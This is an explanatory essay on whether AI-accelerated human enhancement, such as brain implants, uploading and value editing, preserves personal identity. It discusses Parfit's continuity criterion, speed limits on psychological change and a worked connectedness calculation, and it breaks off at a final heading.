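# How fast AI-enabled human enhancement can go without breaking personal identity

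## What would AI-enabled enhancement change in a person, and how close is it?

Human enhancement means improving a person's capacities beyond what treating an illness would require. It includes drugs that sharpen attention, brain implants, genetic changes and, more speculatively, uploading (transferring a mind from a brain to a computer). The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate enhancements, which improve a person within present human limits or just beyond them, from radical ones, which take the person far past those limits. Advanced AI could speed up the invention of both kinds. It could also let a person undergo such changes in less time, which raises the question of whether remaining the same person depends on the speed of a change as well as its size.

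Suppose a clinic offers a healthy forty-year-old woman three procedures. The first would give her reasoning ability well above that of any living mathematician. The second would move her mental functions to a computer in stages over five years. The third would remove a value she dislikes in herself, such as a need to outdo her friends. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, the philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a "Center for Mind Design" in 2045 that sells products like the first two: savant-level mathematics and a bundle named "Merge", which gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud.

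Better reasoning is a change of capacity, meaning what she can do. The transfer changes the physical basis of her mind, and if it works as intended she may notice nothing. Removing the rivalry is value editing, a deliberate change in what a person wants, cares about or judges right. These changes would be harder to separate in practice. A woman who suddenly reasons far better may think her way out of her religion or her politics within a month, although nobody edited her values, and a faulty transfer could damage both her memory and her character.

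Each offer also raises separate questions about whether she would still exist afterwards, whether what she cares about in surviving would be kept, and whether she authorised the change, and the answers can differ. If the clinic removed her rivalry while she slept, without asking, she would almost certainly wake up as herself with most of what she cares about intact, but she would have a strong case against the clinic. She could also formally authorise a transfer that ends her life.

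### What would make her the same person

People ordinarily use "identity" in two senses without distinguishing them. Numerical identity is being the same individual at two times, however much one has changed. A woman of forty is numerically identical to the baby she once was. Narrative identity is a person's sense of who they are, based on the story they can tell about their life. A man who says he is a different person after his divorce is talking about his narrative identity, since he still believes he is the same individual who got married.

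Philosophers disagree about what numerical identity consists in. The main positions, which largely follow the list that Turner and Schneider give, are these:

- **Psychological theories.** A person persists because memories, beliefs, intentions and traits of character carry over from one time to the next. Derek Parfit's version sets a threshold for how many of these links must hold from day to day.
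- **Biological and brain-based theories.** A person is a living human organism or, on the narrower view, a brain, and lasts as long as that thing does. Thought cannot move to a different material and take the person along.
- **Soul and further-fact theories.** Identity consists in something over and above the body and the psychology, traditionally an immaterial soul.
- **No-self theories.** There are experiences but no lasting self beneath them, a view with roots in the Buddha and David Hume. Strictly speaking, nobody survives even an ordinary night.

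The three offers look very different depending on which of these theories is true. On a psychological theory, the five-year transfer could be harmless if the computer preserves her memories and character, while a drastic rewriting of her personality could end her. On a brain-based theory, the transfer kills her, but the clinic can edit her values as heavily as it likes without threatening her existence. Someone who believes in souls would need a reason to think the soul stays with the altered brain or follows the data, and it is hard to see what test could provide one. On a no-self theory, the question of whether she survives doesn't arise, though she can still ask whether the things she cares about will continue.

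Turner and Schneider call the features a person cannot lose without ceasing to exist her essential properties, and argue that knowingly trading one away for superintelligence would be "tantamount to suicide". A person considering enhancement therefore has a stake in the unresolved philosophical dispute over which properties are essential, and medical safety data will not settle it.

### Size, step and pace

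People often defend a proposed change by calling it gradual, which can mean either that the steps are small or that the process is slow. The total size of a change is how different the person is at the end. Step size is how much changes at once, and pace is how much changes per unit of time.

The transfer example shows how total change, pace and step size differ. Suppose the clinic moves the woman's mental functions in sixty equal steps. At one step a month, the process takes five years. At one step an hour, it takes two and a half days. The total change and the step size are the same, but the hourly pace is about 730 times as fast. Now suppose the clinic waits until the last afternoon of the five years and moves everything in a single operation. The average pace over the whole period matches the monthly schedule, but the one step is sixty times as large. An argument that small steps are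 safe gives no reason to reject the hourly schedule, since its steps are as small as the monthly ones, but an argument that she needs time to adjust counts against both the hourly schedule and the single operation.

Measuring pace also requires a unit, and physical and psychological measures can differ widely. If a surgeon replaced a tenth of a woman's neurons in a day with parts that worked exactly as the old ones did, her brain would change very quickly without any change in her psychology. A drug can alter her mood within the hour while leaving almost all of her brain tissue as it was. There is no agreed unit for psychological change, so anyone proposing a psychological speed limit would first have to define what it measures.

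### What AI adds

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He applied the same ratio to neuroscience. The 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists. Amodei was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments take time to run and many depend on the results of earlier ones.

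Within those 5 to 10 years, he expected cures for most mental illness and remedies for everyday problems such as a quick temper or poor focus. He thought it was "probably" possible to improve cognitive functions across the board. He considered uploading almost certainly possible in principle but likely to take longer. He came closest to discussing value editing when he suggested that psychopathy, a condition marked by a lack of empathy, might be treated by returning the adult brain to a more plastic state and then reshaping it. He was very uncertain about this, though inclined to optimism. He offered his neuroscience predictions as guesses and conceded that he had no rigorous method for his parallel list of predictions about physical medicine.

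The tenfold figure describes the pace of research, not how fast any one person changes. A treatment developed in a year could still take a decade to work. But faster research can also make a person change faster if useful interventions arrive in quick succession. Someone who accepts each one as it comes may go through several large changes in the time that earlier generations would have waited for the first.

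One way AI can contribute is by speeding up neuroscience, which it already does by replacing part of the experiment. *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a podcast from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, describes a simulation, or "digital twin", of the mouse visual cortex that Stanford researcher Andreas Tolias built as part of a large brain-mapping project. Amodei says that researchers can experiment on artificial neural networks far more easily than on living brains, and that what they learn may also apply to living brains.

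AI also decodes neural signals. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, a company developing a wearable brain scanner, shows pictures that software reconstructed from the brain scans of people looking at a bus, a bird and a market. Decoding by itself does not alter the mind it reads. It becomes part of enhancement when the machine also sends signals to the brain, or when a person relies on the machine for some of their thinking.

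AI could also help design interventions. Amodei has in mind new drugs that act on neurotransmitters and finer tools for stimulating particular circuits. A system that could predict how a given brain would respond to a drug or stimulation pulse would let a clinic target a trait far more precisely than psychiatry can now.

Finally, AI can act on people directly, through conversation. Amodei finds promise in an "AI coach" that studies a person's interactions and helps them become more effective. This may be a benefit, but a system that talks to someone every day and has information about their weak points and a picture of their best self could also change their values without surgery. Removing an unwanted value might be the first of the three offers that people attempt with a crude version of existing technology.

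### Where the technology stands in late 2026

No radical enhancement of a healthy adult exists yet. Healthy people take stimulants and other drugs to improve alertness or focus, but these are at most moderate enhancements. The most advanced hardware is for patients.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads or stimulates neural activity and links it to a computer. Neuralink, the BCI company that Elon Musk founded, announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial of its implant. A pivotal trial is a late stage of testing, and a company can use its results to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with more than 30 participants and that people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, may be eligible for the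 trial. The company did not announce how many people would take part or for how long, and the implant remains investigational.

A surgical robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the brain, and software translates the brain activity that accompanies an intended movement into commands for a computer. The implant does not cure paralysis or bring back movement, sensation or natural speech. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies for people with quadriplegia and people with severe speech impairment, and a planned one for people with severe vision impairment, but none for healthy adults.

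Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's brain implant, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years when he got it in January 2024. He had been working a computer with a stick held in his mouth, and he can now move a cursor by thinking. The implant has greatly increased what he can do, though from a level far below the ordinary one. It reads signals from his motor cortex, and nothing in Vance's account in *The Merge* suggests that he reasons differently or wants different things because of it. Vance therefore overstates the change when describing him as having AI fused into his brain and as the start of a new era for humanity. Vance, who has reported on Neuralink for eight years, does not claim to know how fast implants or AI will progress.

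Merge Labs' stated aim is human enhancement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company in a personal capacity, and it raised $252 million in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI, an investor, expects AI to speed up the company's bioengineering and to interpret a user's intent from weak and noisy signals.

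In Core Memory's interview *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the founders say they want to detect neural activity with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, compared with a few millimetres for electrodes. They also want to add proteins to the neurons to make their signals clearer. Ultrasound might also change neural activity. Medical trials would come first and wide use later, since, as co-founder Sumner Norman puts it, "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum". Most of the necessary technology does not exist in usable form. For example, no current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through a brain. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years. Investors are already looking further ahead. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley that expects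 people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains, which raises concerns about consent.

Uploading is much further off. The closest thing to it is a simulated fruit fly that the company Eon Systems made public in March 2026. The company's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives the most careful description of the simulation's limits. The team took a published wiring diagram of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and ran it with a very simple model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. They connected this to a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, activity spreads through the brain model, a handful of output neurons steer the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next. The fly walks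 towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats.

The simulated fly largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and visual input barely affects its behaviour. Its movements come from controllers that learned to imitate real flies. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog from Nexithon Technologies, nonetheless says that the team did not train a model on fly behaviour and that the behaviour emerged from structure. Eon Systems claims less, and warns against reading the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. For personal identity, the lack of learning is the most serious gap. A human upload with the same defect might start with all of a person's memories but never form new ones, which on a psychological theory of identity would be a poor sort of survival. A human brain also has some 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times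 as many as a fly's.

Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain would predict how human brains respond, but it would not contain anyone's memories. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team hopes to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. The scans resolve detail at about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons. The article also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or scientifically useful.

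Such a model could still matter a lot for the other two offers. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) states that it is impossible today to predict in detail how a brain will respond to a given task, disease or clinical intervention. If a clinic offered to remove the woman's rivalry tomorrow, it could not tell her what else she would lose. The five years of scanning are also an example of the delay Amodei allowed for, because a faster computer does not shorten a volunteer's hour in the scanner.

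## How fast can a mind change before the person ceases to exist?

Psychological theories of identity are the most sensitive to the speed of mental change. The best-known version, which Parfit (1984) set out in *Reasons and Persons*, includes a numerical threshold for how much a person can lose within a single day. Under this theory, a loss beyond that threshold ends the person, however good the result.

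### From single links to a chain

Parfit begins with John Locke's seventeenth-century claim that people cannot have committed a crime unless they now remember it. This fails as a theory of survival because people forget much of what they do, sometimes within hours. Parfit keeps the idea that psychology makes someone the same person over time, but revises the theory in steps.

Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections between a person's mind at different times. A memory connects a woman to the day she remembers, and an intention connects her to the later act that carries it out. A belief, desire or character trait also counts as a connection for as long as she keeps it. Connectedness comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand of these connections between the woman today and the woman yesterday, or only one.

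A single connection would not make her the same person, so the theory needs a threshold. Parfit thinks nobody could plausibly define it exactly, but he says there are enough connections if a person keeps, from one day to the next, at least half as many as almost everyone keeps in real life. He calls this strong connectedness.

Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Strong connectedness cannot be identity because it lacks this property. A man of sixty is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and so on back through each earlier day, but he may share few memories or plans with himself at forty. Parfit therefore defines psychological continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The person must be strongly connected from each day to the next, but the two ends of the chain need not share anything.

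Two conditions complete the criterion. Nobody else may be continuous with the original person, since two people cannot both be identical with one. The continuity must also have the right kind of cause. The Narrow version accepts only the normal cause, which includes the survival of the person's own brain. The Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest accepts any cause at all. Parfit prefers the two wider versions. He compares them to artificial eyes, which would give a blind person something just as good as seeing, even if we refused to call it that.

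### Half a mind a day

A chain breaks if any one link fails, so if a treatment wiped out nearly all of a woman's memories, beliefs and desires within a day, she would cease to exist on this criterion, even if the person who remained was healthy, clever and pleased with the result. Parfit says that half the normal number of connections is enough, which does not strictly rule out 45%. Later writers tend to treat half as the cut-off, and the rest of this section does the same.

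Holmen (2022), in *A Note on Psychological Continuity Theories of Identity and Neurointerventions*, uses the psychological continuity criterion to compare two ways of reforming a criminal offender whose connections to his former self fall into four equal parts. A "sweeping" intervention replaces all four at once, so almost nothing connects the man before the treatment with the man after it, and the state has in effect killed him. A "gradual" scheme replaces one part per session. Each session leaves him with three-quarters of the psychology he had just before it, so continuity is preserved, and after four sessions he has the same psychology that the sweeping intervention would have given him. A state could therefore transform offenders and avoid the charge of killing them by limiting what it changed in each session.

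Holmen thinks the gradual scheme makes it more pressing to ask which changes of character a state may impose, but he does not conclude that the scheme would be acceptable. He admits that nobody knows how many connections are needed and that the technology is a long way off. His evidence includes drugs that reduce craving for alcohol, a study in which magnetic stimulation of the frontal cortex shifted people's political and religious beliefs, and another in which researchers implanted memories in sleeping mice.

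The argument has a gap because Holmen measures psychological change per session, while Parfit measures it per day. If the clinic fitted all four sessions into one afternoon, each would still preserve three-quarters of the offender's psychology, but none of the psychology he had that morning would remain by the end of the day. By Parfit's daily rule, he would cease to exist. To survive, he needs enough time between sessions as well as small changes in each.

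A complete change would not need much time, however. If surgeons replaced half of a woman's connections at noon on Monday and the other half at one o'clock on Tuesday, no 24-hour period would contain more than half of the change. She would have an entirely new psychology within 25 hours, and she would still exist.

The losses need not be so carefully planned. Suppose a woman keeps 51% of her connections each day, forms enough new ones to hold the total steady, and loses old and new ones at the same rate. The share of her original connections that remains after *n* days is 0.51 to the power *n*, which is 26% after two days, 13% after three, and about 0.9% after a week. If she started with 5,000 connections, about 45 would be left at the end of the week, and probably none a week later. Yet she would have passed the test every day. Continuity alone therefore permits very fast change, because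 it compares each day only with the next and not with the start.

On Parfit's view, this kind of survival would be worth much less than ordinary survival, because he holds that identity is not what matters and that connectedness is more important than continuity. The woman would still exist at the end of the week, but she would have lost nearly all her connectedness to the person she was at the start. Whether a slower schedule would be better for her is a separate question.

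The cause of the change may matter as well. On the Narrow version, a character stays continuous if it changes radically through ageing, experience or deliberate effort, but not if the radical change is unwanted and comes from tampering with the brain. Holmen sets this condition aside as irrelevant to his argument, but it could be decisive for an unwilling offender. Parfit does not say whether many small unwanted changes add up to a radical one. If they do, the gradual scheme fails on the Narrow version too, and slowing it down would not help.

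### What to count, and why by the day

The limit of half a mind a day depends on how one counts psychological connections. In a note, Parfit concedes that there are many ways to count them and that some kinds should weigh more than others. He would give more weight to distinctive connections, since all English speakers share a vast number of memories of how to speak English.

The limit depends heavily on whether we count connections that most people share. Suppose 4,000 of the woman's 5,000 connections are things like grammar, walking and knowing what a spoon is for, and only 1,000 are particular to her. If a procedure erased all 1,000 in an hour, she would keep 80% of her connections and easily survive if every connection counts, but she would have none left and be dead if the common ones are ignored. It is also unclear how to divide a mind into units. A belief in God could count as one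 connection, like a belief about a bus timetable, or as hundreds, because so many other beliefs and habits depend on it.

Using the day as the unit is just as hard to justify. An earlier article, Parfit (1973), used it for memory, which is continuous between two times if on every day in between the person remembered the previous day. The day is a natural unit for memory because people sleep each night and nearly everyone wakes up remembering something of the day before. But there is no similar reason to check someone's values or ambitions every 24 hours. Nothing in the theory favours one unit over another, yet the choice largely sets the speed limit. A complete replacement could take little more than an hour if the unit were an hour, but would take at least a month if the unit were a month.

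Clock time may be the wrong measure of how fast a mind changes. If a computer ran an uploaded mind a hundred times as fast as a brain, that mind would go through more than three months of thought and experience in a day. A daily limit on change would then treat all the ordinary forgetting and changes of plan over those months as one day's change. It would make more sense to measure pace against the amount of experience a person has had, though that would need another unit.

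### Sudden improvement

A clinic that offers mathematical genius would add to a mind, and additions may not count against the daily allowance. More (2014), in *The Diachronic Self*, distinguishes augmentative changes, which keep at least some of an existing trait while adding to it or altering it, from deteriorative changes, which weaken or destroy a trait without any compensating addition. He measures connectedness by how much of the earlier person survives in the later one, regardless of how much of the later person is new. On this measure, pure addition would have no speed limit. If the woman with 5,000 connections acquired 20,000 new skills and ideas overnight, she would have kept all of her old psychology, even though it would make up only a fifth of her mind.

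Real improvements would rarely add to a person without taking anything away. As More points out, gaining serenity means giving up anger, and a sudden, drastic improvement can replace a person just as a massive stroke can. Connectedness depends on how much changes, not on whether the change is for the better. A leap in the woman's reasoning ability might look like a pure addition on the day of the procedure but cause most of its losses later, as it led her to give up old beliefs.

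Max More tests his view on an operation imagined by the philosopher Raymond Martin. The painless, almost instantaneous procedure makes people stronger, more generous and more intelligent, but the more they change, the more of their personal memories they lose. Martin expects that most people would choose it even though a radical version would cost them their identity. More agrees that many would choose it, but denies that most of them would lose their identity. He thinks connectedness depends heavily on values and only slightly on memories, and that people would be unlikely to choose an ideal self who lacked their values. In his view, only someone who rejected most of her current self would be replaced by a different person.

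This reply is partly true by definition, because More holds that a "value" a person would willingly discard was never really one of their values. On this view, a woman who asks a clinic to remove her need to outdo her friends would lose only a desire, whatever part it had played in her life. Anyone who ranks memories and values differently also has no reason to accept his verdict on the operation.

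### Replacing a person's moral traits

The limit is much lower if moral traits are given the most weight. In *Moral Enhancement Can Kill*, Crutchfield (2018) starts from experiments in which people judged that a change in someone's moral traits altered that person's identity more than memory loss did. He imagines a woman with a hundred moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, who is given a drug that replaces them all at once with different ones. If moral traits are essential to identity, he argues, she no longer exists, and whoever gave her the drug has killed her. The new person may share her memories and believe that no one has died.

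If we simply count connections, the woman would probably survive, because a hundred traits are few compared with several thousand memories, beliefs and habits. Crutchfield's conclusion follows only if moral traits outweigh everything else combined or are themselves indispensable. His evidence is what ordinary people think, and he openly assumes that they are not badly wrong about identity.

Speed also matters to Crutchfield's case, because he stipulates that the drug replaces the woman's traits completely and all at once. He accepts that existing theories of identity allow for dramatic change if it is continuous. If the drug swapped one trait at a time, no single swap would seem to kill her, yet he thinks the person at the end might still be someone else. This is a sorites paradox, like the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as someone removes the grains one by one. Crutchfield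 mentions two likely solutions. One is that she dies at an exact point, though nobody can know where it is. The other is that the answer depends on who is asking, so a colleague at a charity who knew her only for her compassion could truly say that she is gone, while her family could truly say that she is still there.

He makes an exception for volunteers. If someone takes the drug because she wants to be a better person, that wish is itself a moral trait, and it may last through the whole procedure and preserve her identity. If that is right, consent can affect whether a person survives, as well as whether anyone has wronged her. But it seems doubtful that one trait would be enough when the other ninety-nine have gone, and a drug that replaced every trait would replace the wish as well.

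### Methuselah

Parfit's chain lets a person survive the loss of every original connection. The American philosopher David Lewis rejected this, using the example of Methuselah, who lives for more than 900 years in the Bible. Even if Methuselah changes no faster than other people, he lives so long that eventually nothing connects him directly with his youth.

On Parfit's criterion, Methuselah is one person throughout his life. According to the New York University handout *Lewis* (2001), Lewis defined a person as the largest possible collection of stages, or short stretches of a life, that are all psychologically related to one another. The young and the very old Methuselah are not related in this way, so on Lewis's definition they are different people who lived in the same body. In *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, Campbell (2001) treats this view as a departure from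 the standard psychological theory, which does not require a direct connection between a person now and the same person in the distant future.

Under Lewis's definition, the small steps and long pauses in Holmen's gradual scheme make no difference, because every stage of a person has to be related to every other stage. A person ends when the total change is too great, and pace determines only how soon that happens. If connectedness ran out after 150 years at the ordinary pace, for example, a man who changed 150 times as fast would reach that point in a year. The woman who keeps 51% of her connections each day would reach it in about a week, if 1% is too little to remain the same person. Like Methuselah, people who undergo rapid enhancement could change too much to remain the same person, but within an ordinary lifespan.

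This view leads to a strange way of counting people. Methuselah's psychology fades gradually, so no birthday marks the end of one person and the start of another. At 400, he belongs to one collection of stages that extends back towards age 300 and to another that extends forward towards age 500. Two or more people must therefore share his body at the same time and think the same thoughts.

Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) that identity and connectedness cannot both be what matters in survival, as Lewis wanted, because identity is all-or-nothing while connectedness has degrees even in ordinary lives. Parfit would rather say that Methuselah is one man who has less and less reason for special concern about his distant future. This avoids the claim that several people share one body, but it also means that his theory of identity provides no safeguard against rewriting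 a person over a few days.

### Cases with no answer

The philosopher Bernard Williams used a series of small steps to argue against psychological theories of personal identity. He considered a range of possible operations on a man's mind, each changing it slightly more than the one before, up to an operation that leaves no psychological connection between the man before and after. The man would survive the smallest change. If no small difference between two operations could decide whether he survives, he must also survive the largest, so his survival does not depend on psychology.

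Parfit answers with the Combined Spectrum, a range of possible operations that change his body and mind by increasing degrees. At the near end, surgeons do nothing. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and he wakes up with a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo and a new enjoyment of acting. Further along, they replace more cells, and the person who wakes up is more like Garbo and less like him. At the far end, they destroy his body and build an exact copy of Garbo at thirty out of new matter.

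The person at the far end is plainly not Parfit, so Williams's conclusion that he survives throughout can't apply here. Either there is a sharp line somewhere in the range, where replacing a few more cells and losing one more trait makes the difference between life and death, or "Will I survive?" has no answer in the middle cases, even for someone who knows every fact about what will happen to him. Parfit finds the sharp line much harder to believe, especially since we could never discover where it was. If he is right, there is a range of speeds at which a mind could change and it would be neither true nor false that the person survived.

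The cases in the spectrum are separate operations of different sizes, not stages of one long treatment, and making the change gradually alters the result. If surgeons changed a man slightly every day for thirty years, he would be strongly connected each day to the person he was the day before. On a wide version of the criterion, he would therefore still exist at the end, whereas the same transformation in one operation would destroy him. This example assumes that the surgeons are turning him into an invented character, because if the target were Garbo, the final person could also count as a continuation of her.

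A clinic could not find out by experiment how fast a change must be to end a person's existence. Patients' reports that they still felt like themselves would prove very little. Parfit makes this point about the Combined Spectrum, his thought experiment in which varying proportions of a person's body and mind are replaced with Greta Garbo's. Who someone is, he says, "cannot be shown by who he thinks he is". Someone with half of Garbo's memories might be equally sure of being either person.

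### If a person is an organism

Biological theories, as Holmen notes, imply quite different answers. The offender would survive both the sweeping intervention and the gradual one, provided his body stayed alive. The woman who loses half her connections every day would continue to exist, and Methuselah would be the same person throughout his life. A person would survive purely mental change at any speed, even if it erased all their memories and character in a few seconds.

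Crutchfield anticipates this reply to his argument. If only bodies live and die, the woman whose moral traits the drug replaces has not died. But he thinks she has still suffered what makes death bad, because she has lost everything. A defender of the biological view can accept that the loss may be terrible and still insist that she is the one who suffered it.

For these biological theories, the question is how fast tissue can be replaced. A body replaces most of its cells several times over a lifetime, and Parfit compares this to a wooden ship that stays the same ship through fifty years of piecemeal repairs. Destroying the body and building a copy from new matter is very different, even if the copy is perfect. Cases in which surgeons replace parts of a living brain, quickly or slowly, fall between these two, and a biological theory needs its own speed limit for them.

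## Is a slow change better for the person than a fast one?

On Parfit's criterion, a person can survive a week in which she loses almost everything she remembers, wants and believes, but few people would be content with that. Philosophers use "what matters in survival" to mean whatever gives someone a self-interested reason to care about a future individual. This may differ from continuing to exist, so a slow change might preserve more of what matters than a fast one, even if the person would survive both.

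### Caring by degrees

On the traditional view, identity itself is what matters, so the woman at the clinic should care about next year's toothache because it will be hers. Parfit thinks that connectedness and continuity matter instead, and that continuity alone would not be enough. Suppose a man learns that in two days he will remember nothing earlier than tomorrow. His chain of memory will be intact, but most people in his position would deeply regret the loss. He could also stop loving everyone he now loves and replace all his aims without breaking the chain.

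If connectedness matters and comes in degrees, concern for one's future may come in degrees too. Parfit claims that it can be rational to care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow, because far fewer connections will hold by then. This discount is for lost connections, not for time itself. In an ordinary life it barely applies to the near future, because a person is connected to herself next month nearly as closely as to herself tomorrow. A fast enough enhancement would weaken those connections as much in a month as forty years normally would, so the discount would apply to next month too.

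Parfit permits the discount but doesn't require it, and he doesn't think it excuses neglect. He compares future selves to future generations, who "have no vote", and argues that people may not treat their own future selves in ways that would be wrong if someone else were the victim. A woman who accepted a quick enhancement that would cripple her at eighty could not justify the choice by saying that the eighty-year-old will be almost a stranger.

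It also matters which features change, not only how much the person changes. Parfit calls it "too crude" to say that half the usual connectedness would make a future half as good as ordinary survival, because people care which features they lose. If hypnosis rid him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and his memories of a wretched life, he would be much less connected to his earlier self and better off. But a man who lives for socialism and Wagner should dread any process that would take away his political convictions and his ear for music. The woman's rivalry is like Parfit's untidiness, since she wants to lose it. Removing it would break a connection to her earlier self that she has no wish to keep, so she has no reason to make that loss gradual for its own sake.

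Jeff McMahan's *Utilitarianism and Interests* builds a general account of interests on the same idea. The strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and on how closely she is related to her future self in the ways that justify self-concern. These interests are time-relative, so she can have a weak interest today in something that will matter enormously to her later.

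McMahan departs from Parfit in two ways. He counts a psychological link only if both ends of it are states of the same functioning brain matter, so he would have no self-interested reason to care what happens to a perfect replica of himself. He also thinks that a little self-concern can remain after every psychological link is gone. He would still have reason to fear being tortured after a process that erased his whole psychology but left his brain conscious. However, he doubts that this bare continuity of consciousness gives anyone much reason to look forward to distant benefits, such as those an enhancement clinic sells.

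Dennis McKerlie discusses a case from McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing* that resembles a sudden radical enhancement. A treatment called the Cure saves a patient's life but causes total amnesia and a new personality. On McMahan's account, the patient now has only a weak interest in the life that would follow, however good it would be. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethics of Killing*, a review of the book, contrasts this present interest with a being's interests in the ordinary sense, which cover the goods of its whole life. The Cure is clearly worth having when judged over the patient's whole life, but it may be little better than dying when judged by the patient's interests at the time of the decision.

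### Whether the route adds anything

Nothing so far favours slowness as such. Two procedures might turn the woman into exactly the same person, one overnight and one over ten years. Joao Fabiano, in *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, argues that she would not lose the same amount in both cases. He compares someone who plans to become better and works at it with someone who takes a pill and is instantly just as good. For him, the difference is the number of intentions, deliberations and desires that connect the earlier person with the later one. He doesn't think effort has value in itself, because if it did, people could add value to anything by making it pointlessly hard.

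Fabiano's main example is a racist who gradually comes to care equally about people of every race, through reflection and experience. He passes through many stages, each closely tied to the next. A drug with the same result might leave only a handful of stages between the racist and the person who replaces him. Fabiano concludes that near-instant enhancement is closer to death, while slow improvement is closer to a long life.

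This comparison is partly unfair. A long life is better than a sudden stroke partly because it contains more years, but the man who takes the pill also gets to live the years that the other man spends reforming himself. More stages also need not mean more links between the start and the end. If a clinic split the pill into ten yearly doses and the man gave them no thought, he would pass through many more stages but form few extra intentions. Still, Fabiano seems right that slow change often gives people time to deliberate, carry out plans and remember why they changed. Those are real connections between the start and the end, and someone who changes overnight has little chance to form them. How many a person would form is a factual matter that depends on how they spent the time.

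Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, doubts that slowing the change helps much. The philosopher John Danaher had asked him why people could not become posthuman (far beyond present human capacities) in gradual stages, each strongly linked to the one before. Agar grants that abrupt change is more frightening. But he argues that people have good reason to resist dementia whether it arrives overnight or over ten years, so they can have good reason to reject a gradual transition too.

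The dementia example is less decisive than it may seem, because almost everyone agrees that dementia is bad, while Agar and Danaher disagree about whether radical enhancement is. Agar bases his case against it on what people now value. They love Jane Austen's novels for what they learn from them about human beings, and they care about distinctively human ways of relating to a husband or a child. He sees nothing objectively inferior in being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but believes that his own values make it wrong for him to become either. Someone with different values could therefore accept his reasoning and still choose radical enhancement.

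His reply does weaken the case for going slowly, because it shows that a gradual loss may hurt less without being any smaller. Parfit quotes a passage from Marcel Proust in which the narrator dreads losing his friends, and dreads it more when he realises that he will eventually stop minding. Ten years of small adjustments might spare the woman any grief, because by the time she lost each attachment she would no longer want it.

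### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how these considerations combine, though the numbers are invented and nobody can measure connectedness this precisely. Suppose the woman has fifty years to live, and score each year by multiplying its quality by her connectedness that year to her present self. Without enhancement, both figures stay at 1, so her future scores 50. Enhancement raises quality to 3 but lowers connectedness. These changes happen at once on the fast route and at a steady rate over ten years on the slow one, after which both figures stay constant.

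If her final connectedness is 0.2, each year after the fast change is worth 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, and fifty such years make 30. After the slow change, forty years at the same 0.6 make 24. The ten transition years add 10.7, because for much of that time her life is already better and she is still fairly closely connected to her present self.

| Connectedness at the end | No change | Slow change | Fast change |
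|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 by either route | 50 | 34.7 | 30 |
| 0.8 by either route | 50 | 113.7 | 120 |
| 0.5 if slow, 0.2 if fast | 50 | 74.2 | 30 |

At 0.2, a slow change softens the loss, but refusing would be better for her, much as Agar's dementia example suggests. At 0.8, she should change quickly, because going slowly only postpones a better life that she has every reason to want. In these cases, a slow change is better than both a fast one and refusal only if it leaves her more connected at the end, which Fabiano expects it to do.

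In one narrow exception, the slow change scores slightly higher than both the fast change and no change. This happens when both routes lead to the same final connectedness, between about 0.32 and 0.45. At 0.4, for instance, the slow change scores 61, against 60 for the fast change and 50 for none. Its lead over the better alternative never exceeds about 2.2 points.

By the same arithmetic, she could also do well by stopping early, an option the table leaves out. If the full change would reduce her connectedness to 0.2, the best time to stop on the slow route is a little under four years in, when quality has reached 1.75 and connectedness is still 0.7. By stopping there for good, she would score about 61, more than by refusing or completing the change. A fast change to the same point would do equally well, but she would have to know in advance where to aim. On the slow route she could find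 out as she went, provided that she could still tell when to stop and the clinic would let her. Agar, similarly, would rather survive as a moderately enhanced version of himself than undergo radical enhancement.

Two of the calculation's assumptions are questionable. First, it holds an unenhanced person's connectedness at 1 for fifty years, although everyone changes over time. If hers fell steadily to 0.5 through ordinary life, refusing enhancement would score only 37.5, and the slow change at 0.2 would look much less bad by comparison. Second, it treats every lost link as a loss, so shedding the rivalry would lower her score.

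### Whether connectedness should count at all

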